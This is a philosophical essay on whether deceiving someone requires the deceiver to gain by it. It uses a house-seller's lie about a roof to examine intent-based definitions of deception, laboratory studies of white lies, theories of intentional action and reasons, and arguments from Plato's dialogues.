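# Deceiving on a mistaken view of one's own interests

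## What does it mean to deceive on a mistaken view of one's own interests?

To deceive someone is, roughly, to cause them to believe something false. Dictionaries define it in about this way, but most philosophers think that definition is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) notes that under it, a white object that looks red in a certain light deceives whoever sees it, and so does a speaker who passes on her own honest mistake. The definition that the entry treats as traditional therefore adds that the deceiver causes the false belief intentionally, and knows or believes that it is false.

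Neither wording mentions what the deceiver gains. People usually deceive to get something else, such as money or a quiet life, and they think that giving someone a false belief will help them get it. Sometimes they are wrong. Theories of deception differ on whether this matters. A definition might mention the gain the deceiver expects, the gain she actually gets, or neither.

Suppose Mara wants the highest price she can get for her house, which has an old roof. She tells a buyer, Tom, that a builder replaced the roof last year, and he believes her. She does not know that Tom liked the old roof because it qualified the house for a renovation grant. He had offered 300,000, counting on the grant money, and now he lowers his offer to 285,000.

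Mara's immediate aim was to make Tom believe there was a new roof, and he does. Her further aim was to get a better price. She lied because of a means-end belief, which is a belief that doing one thing will bring about another thing the agent wants, and hers was false. It matters that she lost money because the lie succeeded. If Tom hadn't believed her, she would have kept the 300,000. If mortgage rates had jumped overnight and Tom had cut his offer for that reason, Mara would also have missed her further aim, but the lie would have had nothing to do with it.

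### What the lie was worth

Mara thought a new roof would very probably raise the offer by 10,000, but she allowed for a small chance that it would put the buyer off and cost her 15,000. If *p* is the chance of a rise, the expected gain from the lie is 10,000*p* − 15,000(1 − *p*), which depends on whose estimate of *p* is used.

| Measure | Chance of a rise | Gain from the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Believed benefit: the gain Mara expects, by her own probabilities | 0.9 | +7,500 |
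| Actual expected benefit: the gain to expect given how buyers really behave | 0.2 | −10,000 |
| Realised benefit: what happens with Tom | (he cuts his offer) | −15,000 |

The 0.2 comes from the actual potential buyers, 20% of whom would raise their offer by 10,000 on hearing about a new roof, while 80% would cut it by 15,000. At these amounts, the lie breaks even if 60% would raise their offer. Mara could have been much less confident and still thought the lie worth telling, so her error was much larger than slight optimism. She had the two proportions roughly reversed.

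These measures can also differ in other ways. One buyer in five would have paid more. With such a buyer, Mara would have made 10,000 from the lie, even though its actual expected benefit was still −10,000. If 90% of buyers really did pay extra for new roofs, her forecast would have been sound, and meeting Tom would have been bad luck. A single loss is therefore poor evidence on its own that the liar misjudged anything.

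Actual expected benefit is the hardest of the three measures to define. Given Tom's plans for the grant, the lie was certain to cost Mara 15,000, so if the calculation includes every relevant fact about him, the actual expected benefit equals the realised benefit. The figure of −10,000 makes sense only relative to a population, here the buyers Mara might have faced. A definition that uses this measure must therefore specify the population.

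Moral philosophers draw similar distinctions for the word "wrong". *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, discusses Derek Parfit's proposal that the word has several senses. An act is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong if the agent's beliefs about the facts were true. It is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent knew all the relevant facts. Someone who snatches a baby's candy for fun, unaware that it is poisoned, acts wrongly in the belief-relative sense but saves the child's life. Mara's case is roughly the reverse, though it concerns prudence rather than morality. Her lie was shrewd relative to her beliefs but a blunder relative to the facts.

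Parfit also has an evidence-relative sense, which depends on what the available evidence gives the agent decisive reason to believe. None of Mara's three figures corresponds to it. If a leaflet about the grant had been lying on her kitchen table, her evidence might have supported a much lower *p* than 0.9, whatever she believed. If nobody could have told her about the grant, 0.9 may have been a reasonable guess.

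The magazine article also tries and rejects a simpler scheme, in which "wrong" has a single sense and a clause says what is taken as given, as in "wrong given only her beliefs" or "wrong given only her evidence." Whether a promise binds someone depends on whether she made it freely and on much else, so we can't say what she ought to do given *only* that she promised. That difficulty does not obviously carry over to money. Mara's probabilities already sum up how she thinks everything else might turn out, so we can calculate +7,500 without imagining a world that contains only her beliefs.

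A much older argument depends on the same gap between real and supposed advantage. In Plato's *Republic*, the sophist Thrasymachus defines justice as the advantage of the stronger, meaning the rulers, and agrees that justice also requires obeying whatever the rulers command. Socrates then gets him to admit that rulers sometimes mistake their own advantage. When they do, obedience harms them, so justice is to the disadvantage of the stronger. McAleer (2020), in *Plato's Republic*, calls this the error argument. Cleitophon, a bystander, suggests that Thrasymachus may have meant what the stronger *believe* is to their advantage. On McAleer's reading, the error argument would not apply to that definition, but Thrasymachus rejects it. He says instead that a ruler, strictly speaking, never errs, just as a doctor who gets a patient's case wrong is not a doctor in respect of that mistake.

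Someone who wants to include advantage in a definition of deception on a single occasion could mean real advantage, which excludes Mara, or supposed advantage, which includes her. They could also follow Thrasymachus and say that a deceiver who misjudges her own advantage is, at that moment, not a deceiver in the strict sense, but then there could never be a bad deceiver.

### Other ways for a deceiver to be wrong

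Misjudging the payoff is one of four mistakes that a liar can make, and it is easy to run them together.

Mara can be wrong about the fact she is lying about. Suppose she had been renting the house out, and her letting agent sent a builder up last year and forgot to tell her. Then what she says to Tom is true by accident, and he has learned something about the roof. The usual example is Sartre's story *The Wall*. Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, believes that his comrade Gris is hiding with cousins, and tells his interrogators that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and the guards arrest him and let Ibbieta go. On the traditional definition of lying, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Ibbieta lied, but he did not deceive anyone about where Gris was. "Deceive" is a success verb, so a lie that produces no false belief is at most attempted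 deception.

The liar can also be wrong about whether her audience will believe her. A girl who tells a friend she has no homework has lied even if the friend knows better, because lying does not depend on being believed, although deceiving does. If Tom had already had a surveyor look at the roof, Mara's claim would have failed to deceive him, and if he did not hold it against her, she would have been 15,000 better off than she was when he believed her.

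Mara's mistake is about what the false belief will lead to, and this is the central case. When a lie turns out to be true by accident, or nobody believes it, no false belief results, so there is no completed deception whose gains and losses could be debated. In the roof case, Mara deliberately caused a belief she knew was false, and only the gain is missing. If gain is part of the definition of deception, its absence should make a difference here.

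In the literature, "mistaken deceiving" refers to passing on one's own false belief. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Steffi wrongly believes that there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so, which leaves him with a false belief. Some philosophers count this as deceiving Paul, while many others say that she merely misled him. Any definition of deception has to include or exclude such cases, and most definitions in the present debate follow an error condition, which requires a definition to distinguish deception from misleading someone by mistake. Mara's case is different because she intended Tom to have the false belief, and her mistake was about her own interests.

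The remaining mistake is about what is good for the deceiver herself, and it is harder to pin down.

### Goals and interests

Suppose Tom had wanted a new roof after all. He raises his offer to 310,000, Mara sells, and she uses the money to move to the fishing village where she has wanted to live for years. She knows nobody there and is miserable by Christmas. Her plan worked, but getting what she wanted was bad for her.

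A person's goals are what she wants and pursues, while her interests are what is actually good for her. Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives a well-known account of how the two can differ. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell this from how he feels, and milk would make him worse, whereas clear fluids would soon make him better. To find out what is good for Lonnie, Railton imagines a version of him with full information and faultless reasoning, and asks what this version would want the actual Lonnie to want if he had to take the actual Lonnie's place. What the informed version would want for himself could be different, since he doesn't need more information and the actual Lonnie does. The informed version would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, and the facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances that ground this answer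 give him an objective interest in clear fluids, even if he doesn't want them.

The mistake is also possible on less ambitious views of objective interests. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, discusses theories on which a person's good depends on her own attitudes, and observes that even their defenders tend to accept that her actual desires can lead her away from what would benefit her. His example is a woman desperate to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton's own account will have difficulty achieving all its aims. But the distinction between wanting something and being better off for having it does not depend on that account.

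His device does help sort cases by showing what Mara would give up if she had the full facts. In the roof case, she would give up the lie but still want the highest price, so her mistake was about means. In the fishing-village version, she would no longer want to sell up and move, so getting a better price would no longer serve a purpose.

Where the line between the two mistakes falls depends on how far one follows a person's reasons. Lonnie wants to settle his stomach, and milk is a bad way to do it, so his mistake is at least partly about means, like Mara's with the roof. Her mistake about the village may be too. If she wanted to live there because she thought she would be happy, she made another bad forecast. To be wrong purely about her own good, a person would have to want something for its own sake that was bad for her. Whether and how that can happen is a question about well-being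 that philosophers are far from settling. The roof case is a better place to begin because it avoids that question. Mara's goal there is a price, and anyone can check whether she got it.

It also means that the three measures of benefit worked out for Mara measure progress towards her goal, not whether her interests are served. In the fishing-village version, her realised benefit would be +10,000 even though she would be worse off. A definition that makes deception depend on benefit therefore needs to specify whether benefit means the expected or the actual gain, and whether getting what one wants is enough to count as gaining.

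Definitions of deception differ in how they test whether Mara deceived Tom. For an intent-based definition, the test is whether she intended him to form a false belief. For a benefit-based definition, it is whether sending a misleading signal of this kind benefits the sender, usually judged over many occasions. For a function-based definition, it is whether misleading others is the function of the behaviour, meaning the effect that explains why the behaviour exists.

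## Must a deceiver gain anything by deceiving?

None of the philosophers who define deception by intention requires the deceiver to gain anything, though they disagree about what she must believe and what must change in her victim's mind. Their approach is the usual one. Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, follows "the vast majority of thinkers" in treating intention as necessary.

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan published an influential definition in 1977, and Thomas Carson published his in 2010. James Edwin Mahon proposed another in *A Definition of Deceiving* (2007) and later wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, where he compares all three.

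| | Carson | Mahon | Chisholm and Feehan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the deceiver must intend | To give the victim a false belief or keep one going | The same, by producing evidence for it | Nothing |
| What the deceiver must believe | That the claim is false (on another wording, she need only not believe it) | That the claim is false, and she must be right | Nothing |
| What must happen in the victim's mind | He gains or keeps a false belief | He gains or keeps a false belief because of the evidence | He gains or keeps a false belief, or loses or misses a true one |
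| What the deceiver must gain | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Chisholm and Feehan think that people can deceive without meaning to, but they hold that the intent to deceive is "an essential mark of a lie". Their view is relevant here because Mara's deception was a lie.

The row about belief matters when the deceiver has no opinion. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Michael persuades Gertrude that a bridge is safe when he has no idea whether it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. Mara would be in his position if she had never asked how old her roof was and told Tom it was new because that sounded good. Mahon would not call what Michael does deceiving, because Michael doesn't believe the bridge is unsafe. Whether Carson would depends on the wording of his final definition. The encyclopedia's version requires the deceiver to know or believe that the claim is false, while the version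 Cohen quotes requires only that she not believe it to be true. In the actual roof case, Mara knew the roof was old, so she meets the requirement in both versions.

All three definitions cover deceivers who sustain a false belief instead of creating one. If Tom had already assumed from the fresh gutters that the roof was new, and Mara confirmed it just as he was about to call a surveyor, she would have sustained a false belief that he was otherwise about to lose.

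Mahon's clause about evidence excludes some ways of changing someone's mind. Andrew does not deceive Ben about vampires if he makes him believe in them by operating on his brain or by getting him to read someone else's book. He does deceive Ben if he writes the book himself in order to convince him. Mara's case satisfies the clause because she produced the evidence, her statement, and Tom relied on it.

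Chisholm and Feehan define deception the most broadly. They recognise four ways in which someone's beliefs can change for the worse, and a deceiver can either cause or merely allow each one, which makes eight kinds of deception. If Mara hid the page of a survey that gave the roof's age, and Tom never formed a view about it, they would say that she had deceived him. Mahon would say that she had kept him in the dark rather than deceived him. He points out that not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking that it is Riga.

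None of these disputes affects the original case. Mara intended Tom to believe something she knew was false, and he believed it because she said it. She was wrong about his offer, but her false belief that deceiving him would serve her ends explains why she intended to do it and does not cancel that intention.

One of these theories does refer to the liar's expectations. As Mahon explains in *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying*, Chisholm and Feehan define lying as asserting what one believes to be false, or not true. For them, to assert something, a speaker must believe that the circumstances justify her listener in thinking that she accepts what she says. Don Fallis concludes that on this definition people lie only if they expect to deceive someone about what they believe. It seems to follow that nobody can lie to a murderer who comes to the door asking where his victim is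 hiding, if the speaker can't expect him to trust her. Carson similarly objects that, on this definition, a notoriously dishonest man couldn't lie to people who he knows distrust him. But Mara rightly expected to be believed, and her expectation about the price plays no part in the definition.

The jurist Hugo Grotius gave an older account that does consider advantage, but the hearer's rather than the deceiver's. He held that a lie violates the hearer's right to judge freely. On his view, someone who comforts a sick friend by making him believe something false does not lie, because we can presume that the friend consents, given what he gains. Grotius was separating falsehoods that wrong the hearer from those that don't, and he did not deny that the friend ends up with a false belief.

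### What has to succeed

"Deceive" is a success verb, like "sell". A person can try to sell a house and fail, but if she has sold it, someone has bought it. If she sold it at a ruinous price and still can't pay the debt she sold it to pay off, her plan has failed, but she has still sold the house. Similarly, deceiving someone requires that they end up with a false belief, but not that the deceiver gets what she hoped to gain from it.

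Mara could also have got her money without deceiving anyone. Suppose Tom sees through the lie, realises how badly she needs to sell, and raises his offer by 10,000 out of pity. She then gets exactly the benefit she had hoped for. But he has no false belief about the roof, so she has only attempted to deceive him.

If her letting agent really had replaced the roof, Mara's intention, her forecast and even her loss of 15,000 could be the same as in the original case. But Tom's belief about the roof would be true, so she wouldn't have deceived him about it.

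Mara might still have deceived Tom about herself. According to the philosopher Paul Faulkner, whose view Mahon also describes, a liar tries to mislead her hearer about some fact by misleading him about what she believes. Tom would falsely believe that Mara thought there was a new roof, regardless of what she gained or lost.

### Lies that cost the liar

Mara lost money without expecting to. People also tell lies that they know will cost them something, and economists have studied this in the laboratory. They often use a classification from Erat and Gneezy (2011), in *White Lies*, which depends on who gains. A selfish lie benefits the liar and harms the other person, while a spiteful lie harms both. An altruistic white lie helps the other person at the liar's expense, and a Pareto white lie helps both. ("Pareto" refers to the economist's idea of a change that makes someone better off and nobody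 worse off.)

Mara's lie is hard to classify because its expected and actual consequences may differ. She expected to gain at Tom's expense, which would make it selfish. But if she accepts 285,000, he gets the house for 15,000 less than he was willing to pay, and because the roof really is old, the house still qualifies for the grant. If he also finds out in time to apply, the lie will have helped him and hurt her, making it an altruistic white lie by its results. The classification therefore needs to specify which consequences it refers to.

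This ambiguity is smaller in the laboratory, because the experimenters tell the liar what each outcome pays. In Erat and Gneezy's game, a sender learns that a die has come up 2 and sends a receiver the message "The number rolled was X". The receiver, who knows neither the roll nor how the payoffs depend on it, then picks a number from 1 to 6. In one version, each player gets 20 dollars if the receiver picks 2 and 30 dollars if she picks any other number. Each participant had a one in 20 chance of being paid. About 35% of the 102 senders told the truth, and the rest sent a false number.

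In another version of Erat and Gneezy's experiment, a sender who misled the receiver ended up slightly worse off. Cartwright, Xue and Brown (2021), in *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?*, list this version with 101 senders and a gain of 10 dollars for the receiver if she picked a wrong number. Erat and Gneezy report that a "nonnegligible fraction" were willing to lie on those terms. According to the same list, they did not run a spiteful version, so their results give no evidence about people who would pay to make someone else worse off.

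Whether a false message in the costly version was a knowing sacrifice depends on what the sender expected. Vanberg's *Who never tells a lie?* raised this problem for the version in which both players gain from a wrong pick. Suppose the receiver picks the number in the message with probability *f* and otherwise picks evenly among the other five. A true message then leads her to the right number with probability *f*, and a false one with probability (1 − *f*)/5. These are equal when *f* is 1/6. A sender who thinks *f* is lower than that should expect a true message to be more likely than a false one to mislead her.

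Many senders seem to have reasoned in this way. Vanberg repeated the experiment in Heidelberg with 106 senders and then asked them what they had expected. Of the 32 who told the truth, 24 expected the receiver to pick a different number, and 19 of those 24 said they had chosen their message to get the highest payoff, so those 19 were trying to deceive by telling the truth. Of the 74 who sent a false number, 32 didn't expect the receiver to follow it either, so it's doubtful that they were trying to make her believe it. Vanberg cautions that nobody had a financial reason to answer his questions carefully or honestly.

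The same arithmetic makes the costly version harder to interpret. A sender who cares only about her own money wants the receiver to pick 2. If she thinks the receiver has less than a one in six chance of following her message, she should send a false number, because the receiver is then more likely to pick 2 than if she had told the truth. Her message will look generous even though she sent it for her own gain. Some of the apparent altruists may have been senders like her, and it is impossible to tell how many from the messages alone.

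*Does telling white lies signal pro-social preferences?* (Biziou-van-Pol, Haenen, Novaro and colleagues, 2015) used a game that avoids this problem because the other player makes no choice, and the sender's report alone determines what both players get. People who behaved more altruistically and cooperatively in other economic games were less averse to telling lies that cost them money and helped the other player. That fits the idea that they knew what they were giving up. However, a lie in this game doesn't have to fool anyone to have its effect, so the results are better evidence about costly lying than about costly deception.

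Deception that harms or endangers the deceiver is easier to find outside the laboratory. Someone who lies to the Gestapo about where a Jew is hiding puts herself in danger for another person's sake. If the officers believe her and leave, no one would deny that she has deceived them just because she stood to gain nothing. The experiments show that some people will also tell lies that lose them money when the stakes are a few dollars and the beneficiary is a stranger, although the number of such people is uncertain.

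There is some evidence that people also turn down lies that would pay. Erat and Gneezy took the 35% who told the truth as a sign that many people dislike lying even when everyone would gain from it. Vanberg, however, found no evidence of a pure aversion to lying in a new experiment in which 36 students played in fixed pairs and both players knew that their payoffs would be equal. In the rounds where a wrong guess paid more, senders expected the receiver to follow their message in 67 of 72 cases. Of the 13 studies that Cartwright and colleagues tabulate, ten found some reluctance to tell lies that benefit both sides.

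### A sacrifice and a mistake

A deceiver can end up poorer by knowingly making a sacrifice or by misjudging a gain, and the two cases count against different versions of a benefit condition. Ines, another seller, tells the same lie as Mara but for a different reason. She knows all about the grant, and she wants Tom, an old friend who would never accept a favour, to have her house cheaply. She tells him that the roof is new so that he will lower his offer. He believes her and offers 285,000, as he did with Mara. Once he has bought the house, she tells him the truth in time for him to claim the grant.

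| Possible benefit condition | Ines | Mara |
|---|---|---|
| She expects to make money from the lie | No | Yes |
| She makes money from the lie | No | No |
| She expects the lie to further some aim of hers | Yes | Yes |
| The lie furthers the aim she told it for | Yes | No |

If deceiving someone required expecting a profit, Ines would not have deceived Tom, even though she carefully planned to give him a false belief and succeeded. Ines's case therefore counts against that requirement, but Mara's does not, because Mara expected to make 7,500. If deceiving someone required actually making a profit, neither woman would have deceived him.

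A defender of the benefit condition might answer that Ines did benefit, because she got what she wanted. This stretches "benefit" to cover any aim a person has, including somebody else's good. If the condition is that the deceiver expects to benefit in this broad sense, it excludes almost nobody who deceives on purpose, since people generally act on purpose because they expect to further some aim of theirs. A definition based on intent therefore loses little by leaving the condition out.

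If the stretched condition instead concerns what the deceiver actually achieves, it implies that Ines deceived Tom and Mara did not. Yet both told him the same thing, knowing it was false, and he believed them for the same reason. The only difference is that Ines welcomed his lower offer and Mara did not, which seems a poor reason to say that only Ines deceived him. However, this comparison involves a single sale, and most benefit-based definitions concern signals that a sender uses repeatedly.

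A deceiver can also make a sacrifice that turns out to be pointless. Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues take up Erat and Gneezy's question of whether a supervisor should be truthful with an employee who is doing badly if the truth might hurt his confidence and his later work. Suppose she praises him instead and spends her own evenings covering for his mistakes. He believes her, sees no reason to improve, and loses his job. She knew that she would give something up by lying and was wrong only about what the lie would do for him. Like Mara, she created the false belief she intended but didn't achieve her purpose.

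### Deceiving without meaning to

The case against a benefit condition has so far relied on intention to separate Mara's lie from an honest mistake. The philosopher Alfred Mele argued in 1997 that people can also deceive unintentionally. We say things like "Unless I am deceived, I left my keys in my car", where "deceived" means "mistaken". Mele says the active verb has a corresponding use, to cause someone to believe what is false, and cites the Oxford English Dictionary for it. People can do that without intending to. Mele had told his son that the son's keys were on Mele's desk. He believed this but was wrong, and he says that in this sense he deceived his son.

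Defenders of a function-based definition have replied that the argument depends on the unstated premise that "deceiving" and "causing a false belief" are the same thing. Deceiving someone does involve causing a false belief, but a person who miscalculates a bill and reads out the total may cause one too, and that doesn't make miscalculating a kind of deceiving. Without the premise, Mele's example shows only that he misled his son.

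Mele limited his claim to one use of the word, and if the dictionary is right about that use, he deceived his son in that sense. But this doesn't settle which sense a theory of deception should explain. Suppose Mara's letting agent had wrongly told her that a builder had replaced the roof, and she passed this on to Tom in good faith. On the broad use of the word, she deceived him just as much as if she had lied. Anyone who accepts the error condition wants a definition that distinguishes these cases, and her gains and losses don't distinguish them here. Mara also loses 15,000 when she is honest, and she may have told Tom about the roof in the same hope of a higher offer.

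## Can an act be intentional if it defeats the agent's own purpose?

The intent-based verdict on Mara assumes that she can deceive Tom intentionally even though doing so ruins her plan. The best-known account of acting for a reason allows this. Donald Davidson gave it in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Many philosophers at the time thought that reasons for acting could not be causes, and *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus.

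On Donald Davidson's account, someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude", such as a desire, a moral view or a passing whim, towards actions of some kind. She also believes that what she is doing is an action of that kind, and the attitude and the belief together cause her to act. The belief may be false. Suppose a man steps on your toes because he thinks you stepped on his. If you never did, your conduct can't justify his, but his belief still explains what he did.

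Mara acted on two beliefs of this sort. She correctly believed that telling Tom there was a new roof would convince him, and she mistakenly believed that this would raise his offer. These beliefs, together with her wish for a higher price, caused her to lie.

The word "cause" matters because a person can have a reason for doing something but do it for a different reason. Mara might have wanted a higher price and thought the lie would get it, but lied to Tom about the roof only because she was vain about her house. She would still have lost 15,000, but the lie would not have defeated her purpose in telling it, which was to show off.

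Mara doesn't have to be sure that her plan will work, either. But the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe holds in *Intention* (1957) that a person can't lie to get a better price while accepting that the lie won't get her one. Mara's 10% chance of a lower offer is well short of that. Davidson thinks that people can even do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. A man who presses hard to make ten carbon copies may not know whether all ten are coming through, but if they are, he may be making them intentionally.

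### One act under several descriptions

Mara misled Tom and lowered his offer with the same words. Anscombe and Davidson both think it is normal for an act to be intentional under some descriptions and not under others. *Anscombe's Intention*, a page from the University of Notre Dame course God and the Good Life, quotes her example of a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank is oak, or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same act. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. He has done one thing, which we can describe in several ways, and his wish for light explains it under only some of those descriptions.

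Anscombe tests whether an act is intentional under a description by asking whether a certain kind of "Why?" applies. If we ask Mara why she told Tom that a builder had replaced the roof, she can say that she wanted him to believe it. If we ask why she lowered his offer, she can only say that she didn't know she was doing that. She had thought it might happen but gambled that it wouldn't.

Asking "Why?" also puts the descriptions in order. Anscombe imagines a man who moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water supply, and fills the supply to poison the people inside. Each description gives his intention in doing what the previous one describes. Mara's series would be speaking, telling Tom about the roof, making him believe it, and getting a better price. She never got the better price, so the last description is not true of anything she did, though it still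 gives her aim. She still did the earlier things intentionally. Similarly, if everyone in the house had drunk only wine that week, the man would have poisoned nobody, but he would still have filled the water supply intentionally.

Davidson similarly argues that a person cannot misread a sign intentionally, but that to misread it she must be reading it, which she does intentionally. Someone who makes this kind of mistake does one thing intentionally but fails to get the result she wanted. Mara's loss fits this pattern, since she had to tell the lie to lose money by it. Davidson also lists lying among the things people can only do intentionally. He does not list deceiving, so his list is compatible with Mele's unintentional deceivers.

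In *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying what You Think is False*, Pepp describes a liar whose mistake is much closer to the content of her lie than Mara's is. Sue sees a man on the bus with a bag of beach gear and decides that he is skipping work. He is a colleague she dislikes, but she doesn't recognise him from behind. Later, having just seen this colleague at his desk, she tells their boss that he has skipped work to go to the beach. In a sense she believes this, because she believes it of the man on the bus, who is that colleague. Pepp thinks that Sue is still clearly lying. If so, a speaker can be badly confused about the person she is lying about and still be a liar, and it would be strange if a mistake about house buyers did more to excuse Mara.

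### The reason why she lied and a reason to lie

The thought that Mara had no reason to lie is partly right, as a case in Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* shows. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in a bottle is gin, but it is petrol. Does he have a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it?

Williams finds it very odd to say that a man who wants gin and mistakes petrol for it has a reason to drink the petrol, and natural to say that he only thinks he does. If the man drinks it, his desire for gin and his belief that this is gin explain why, just as they would if the bottle held gin. But Williams denies that this explanation shows he had a reason, because reasons are not only a matter of explanation but also of what it would be rational for a person to do. For Williams, a desire gives someone no reason to do a thing if the desire depends on a false belief,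 or if she is wrong that doing the thing would help to satisfy it. He adds that a man who drinks the petrol is acting rationally relative to his false belief.

So "her reason for lying" can mean two things, which differ in Mara's case. The reason *why* she lied was that she wanted a high price and thought the lie would get her one. But there was no reason *for* her to lie, given what she wanted, because the lie was going to cost her 15,000. Williams also allows that people can have reasons they don't know about, provided the unknown fact is closely enough related to what they are doing. The grant probably qualifies, since the offer she was trying to raise was based on it. If so, Mara had a good reason, unknown to her, to keep quiet about the roof.

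Whether a reason justifies an action in this sense doesn't depend on morality. If the grant had not existed and Tom had paid 310,000, Mara would have had a reason to lie to him, but lying might still have been wrong. Davidson notes an even weaker sense in which every reason a person acts on justifies her action, because from her point of view there was something to be said for it. In that sense, even the petrol drinker's reason justifies his drinking.

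If we define deception by intention, we need to know why Mara lied, because her reason shows that she meant Tom to have a false belief. The definition doesn't require a reason that would justify the lie. Similarly, the man in Williams's example drank what was in the glass even though he had no such reason to drink it.

The two cases do differ in one way. The man is wrong about what he is drinking, so he intentionally drinks what is in the bottle but does not intentionally drink petrol. Mara knew that her claim was false and that she was trying to get Tom to believe it, so she deceived him intentionally. What she did not intend was the lower offer, just as the man did not intend to drink petrol.

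### Did Mara want to deceive Tom?

Plato's *Gorgias* contains a much older argument against all this. Socrates tells Polus, a young admirer of rhetoric, that orators and despots have less power than anyone else in their cities. They kill, banish and rob whomever they see fit, but Socrates says they do almost nothing they wish to do, which Polus calls monstrous.

Socrates argues that a patient who swallows nasty medicine wishes for health, not for the medicine, and that a merchant who risks a sea voyage wishes for wealth, not for the voyage. He generalizes that anyone who does something for the sake of something else wishes for that other thing, not for what he does. Killing or banishing someone, he says, is neither good nor bad in itself, and rulers do it because they think they will be better off. So we wish to do such things if they benefit us, but not if they harm us. A despot who has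 a man killed "because he thinks it better for himself though it is really worse" does what he thinks fit, but not what he wishes.

It seems to follow that Mara did not want to deceive Tom, because the deception was only a means and it harmed her. If a person can't intend to do what she doesn't want to do, then Mara did not intend to deceive him, and her act would not count as deception under an intent-based definition.

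The obvious reply is that Mara wanted to deceive him as a means, under a false belief about what it would get her. Whether this answers Socrates depends on which of his claims we take. When he discusses the medicine, he says that people don't wish for the means at all. That would apply to everyone who lies for gain, including those who get away with it, so it can't be what distinguishes Mara from a successful cheat. Later, when he discusses the despots, he says that people do wish for means that benefit them. This claim does distinguish her from the cheat, but the medicine example doesn't support it, because wanting some things only for the sake of other things doesn't imply wanting them only when they work.

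A desire that depends on a mistake still exists until someone corrects the mistake, and in the meantime it can lead a person to lie. A defender of Socrates could object that Mara would have dropped the idea of deceiving Tom at once if someone had told her about the grant, which suggests that she never really wanted to deceive him. But people also drop beliefs when they learn the facts, and we don't conclude that they never held them.

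Socrates' version also makes what Mara wanted depend on which buyer came. She would have wished to lie to the one buyer in five who would have raised the offer, but she did not wish to lie to Tom, even though she could have had the same thoughts and said the same words to both. That might be acceptable if the question is whether she has power, which is what Socrates and Polus are arguing about. But it is a poor way to find out what she meant to do, because she had decided that before the buyer said anything.

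Socrates does pick out a real use of "want". If someone knocks the glass out of the man's hand and tells him what was in it, he can correctly say, "I didn't want to drink *that*." Mara could say the same about the lower offer, but she couldn't honestly say that she didn't want Tom to believe her.

Even if we accept Socrates' use of "wish", his argument doesn't show that Mara did not deceive anyone. He agrees that despots do what they think best. On his view, a despot who orders an execution that turns out badly for him has still killed someone, but without doing what he wished. By the same reasoning, Mara deceived Tom without doing what she wished, and that is no reason to add a benefit condition to the definition of deception.

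### When the lie works and the goal is bad

In the fishing-village version, the lie gets Mara her price, but the move makes her miserable. Davidson's explanation of why she lied applies more easily here than before, because both of the beliefs she acted on, about what the lie would do, were true.

It is much harder to say whether she had a good reason to lie. On Williams's account, this depends on why she wanted to live in the village. He mentions people who think they have reason to bring something about only because they haven't properly imagined what it would be like. If Mara would have lost interest in the village after picturing a wet November there with nobody to talk to, then her desire to move gave her no reason to lie. But if she would still have wanted to go after learning all the facts and thinking carefully, Williams would say that she did have a reason to lie, even if living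 there was bad for her. In his view, if someone has no interest in getting what he needs, and this doesn't rest on a false belief, then the need alone gives him no reason to pursue it.

Some people would insist that there was a reason for Mara to stay put regardless of what she wanted. Williams calls this an external reason statement. In his example, Owen Wingrave's family tell him that there is a reason for him to join the army because his ancestors were all soldiers, although he hates everything about military life. Williams suspects that no external reason statement is true, and other philosophers disagree. But we can know why Mara lied, and that she meant to, without settling this dispute.

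Anscombe thinks that if someone wants a thing, we can keep asking what they want it for until they tell us what is desirable about it. She compares the relation between wanting and the good to the relation between judging and the true. Someone who judges that it is Tuesday when it is Wednesday has still made a judgement. If the comparison holds, someone who sees something desirable in a life that will make them miserable still wants that life, and what they do to get it can be fully intentional.

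In the *Gorgias*, Polus claims that many wrongdoers are happy and offers Archelaus, the ruler of Macedonia, as proof. According to Polus, Archelaus invited his uncle to court on the pretence of giving him back the kingdom, got him drunk and murdered him. Later he drowned his seven-year-old brother in a well and told the boy's mother that he had fallen in while chasing a goose. Archelaus got the throne, but Socrates replies that if he is unjust, he is wretched, because doing wrong is the greatest of evils for the person who does it.

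If Socrates is right, every unjust deception is bad for the deceiver, however well it works. A definition that requires deception to serve the deceiver's real interests would then imply that nobody has ever unjustly deceived anyone, and so that Archelaus did not deceive his uncle. Most people don't share Socrates' view of happiness, but it would be surprising if we had to refute it before we could say that the uncle was deceived.

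### Willing speakers of falsehood

In Plato's *Hippias Minor*, the sophist Hippias says that Homer made Achilles truthful and Odysseus false, and that they are opposites. When Socrates asks what a person needs in order to be false, Hippias says that false people are able and intelligent, and that they know what they are doing. Socrates then asks about three times seven hundred. Hippias is good at arithmetic, so he could give a wrong answer every time if he wanted to. An ignorant man trying to do the same might give the right answer, 2,100, by accident. So the person best able to speak falsely about numbers is the one who knows the truth about them.

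The skill Socrates describes is knowledge of the subject, and Mara has it, because she knows how old her roof is. She doesn't know enough about house buyers, which makes her bad at profiting from lies, but his argument about numbers doesn't require a false person to be good at that.

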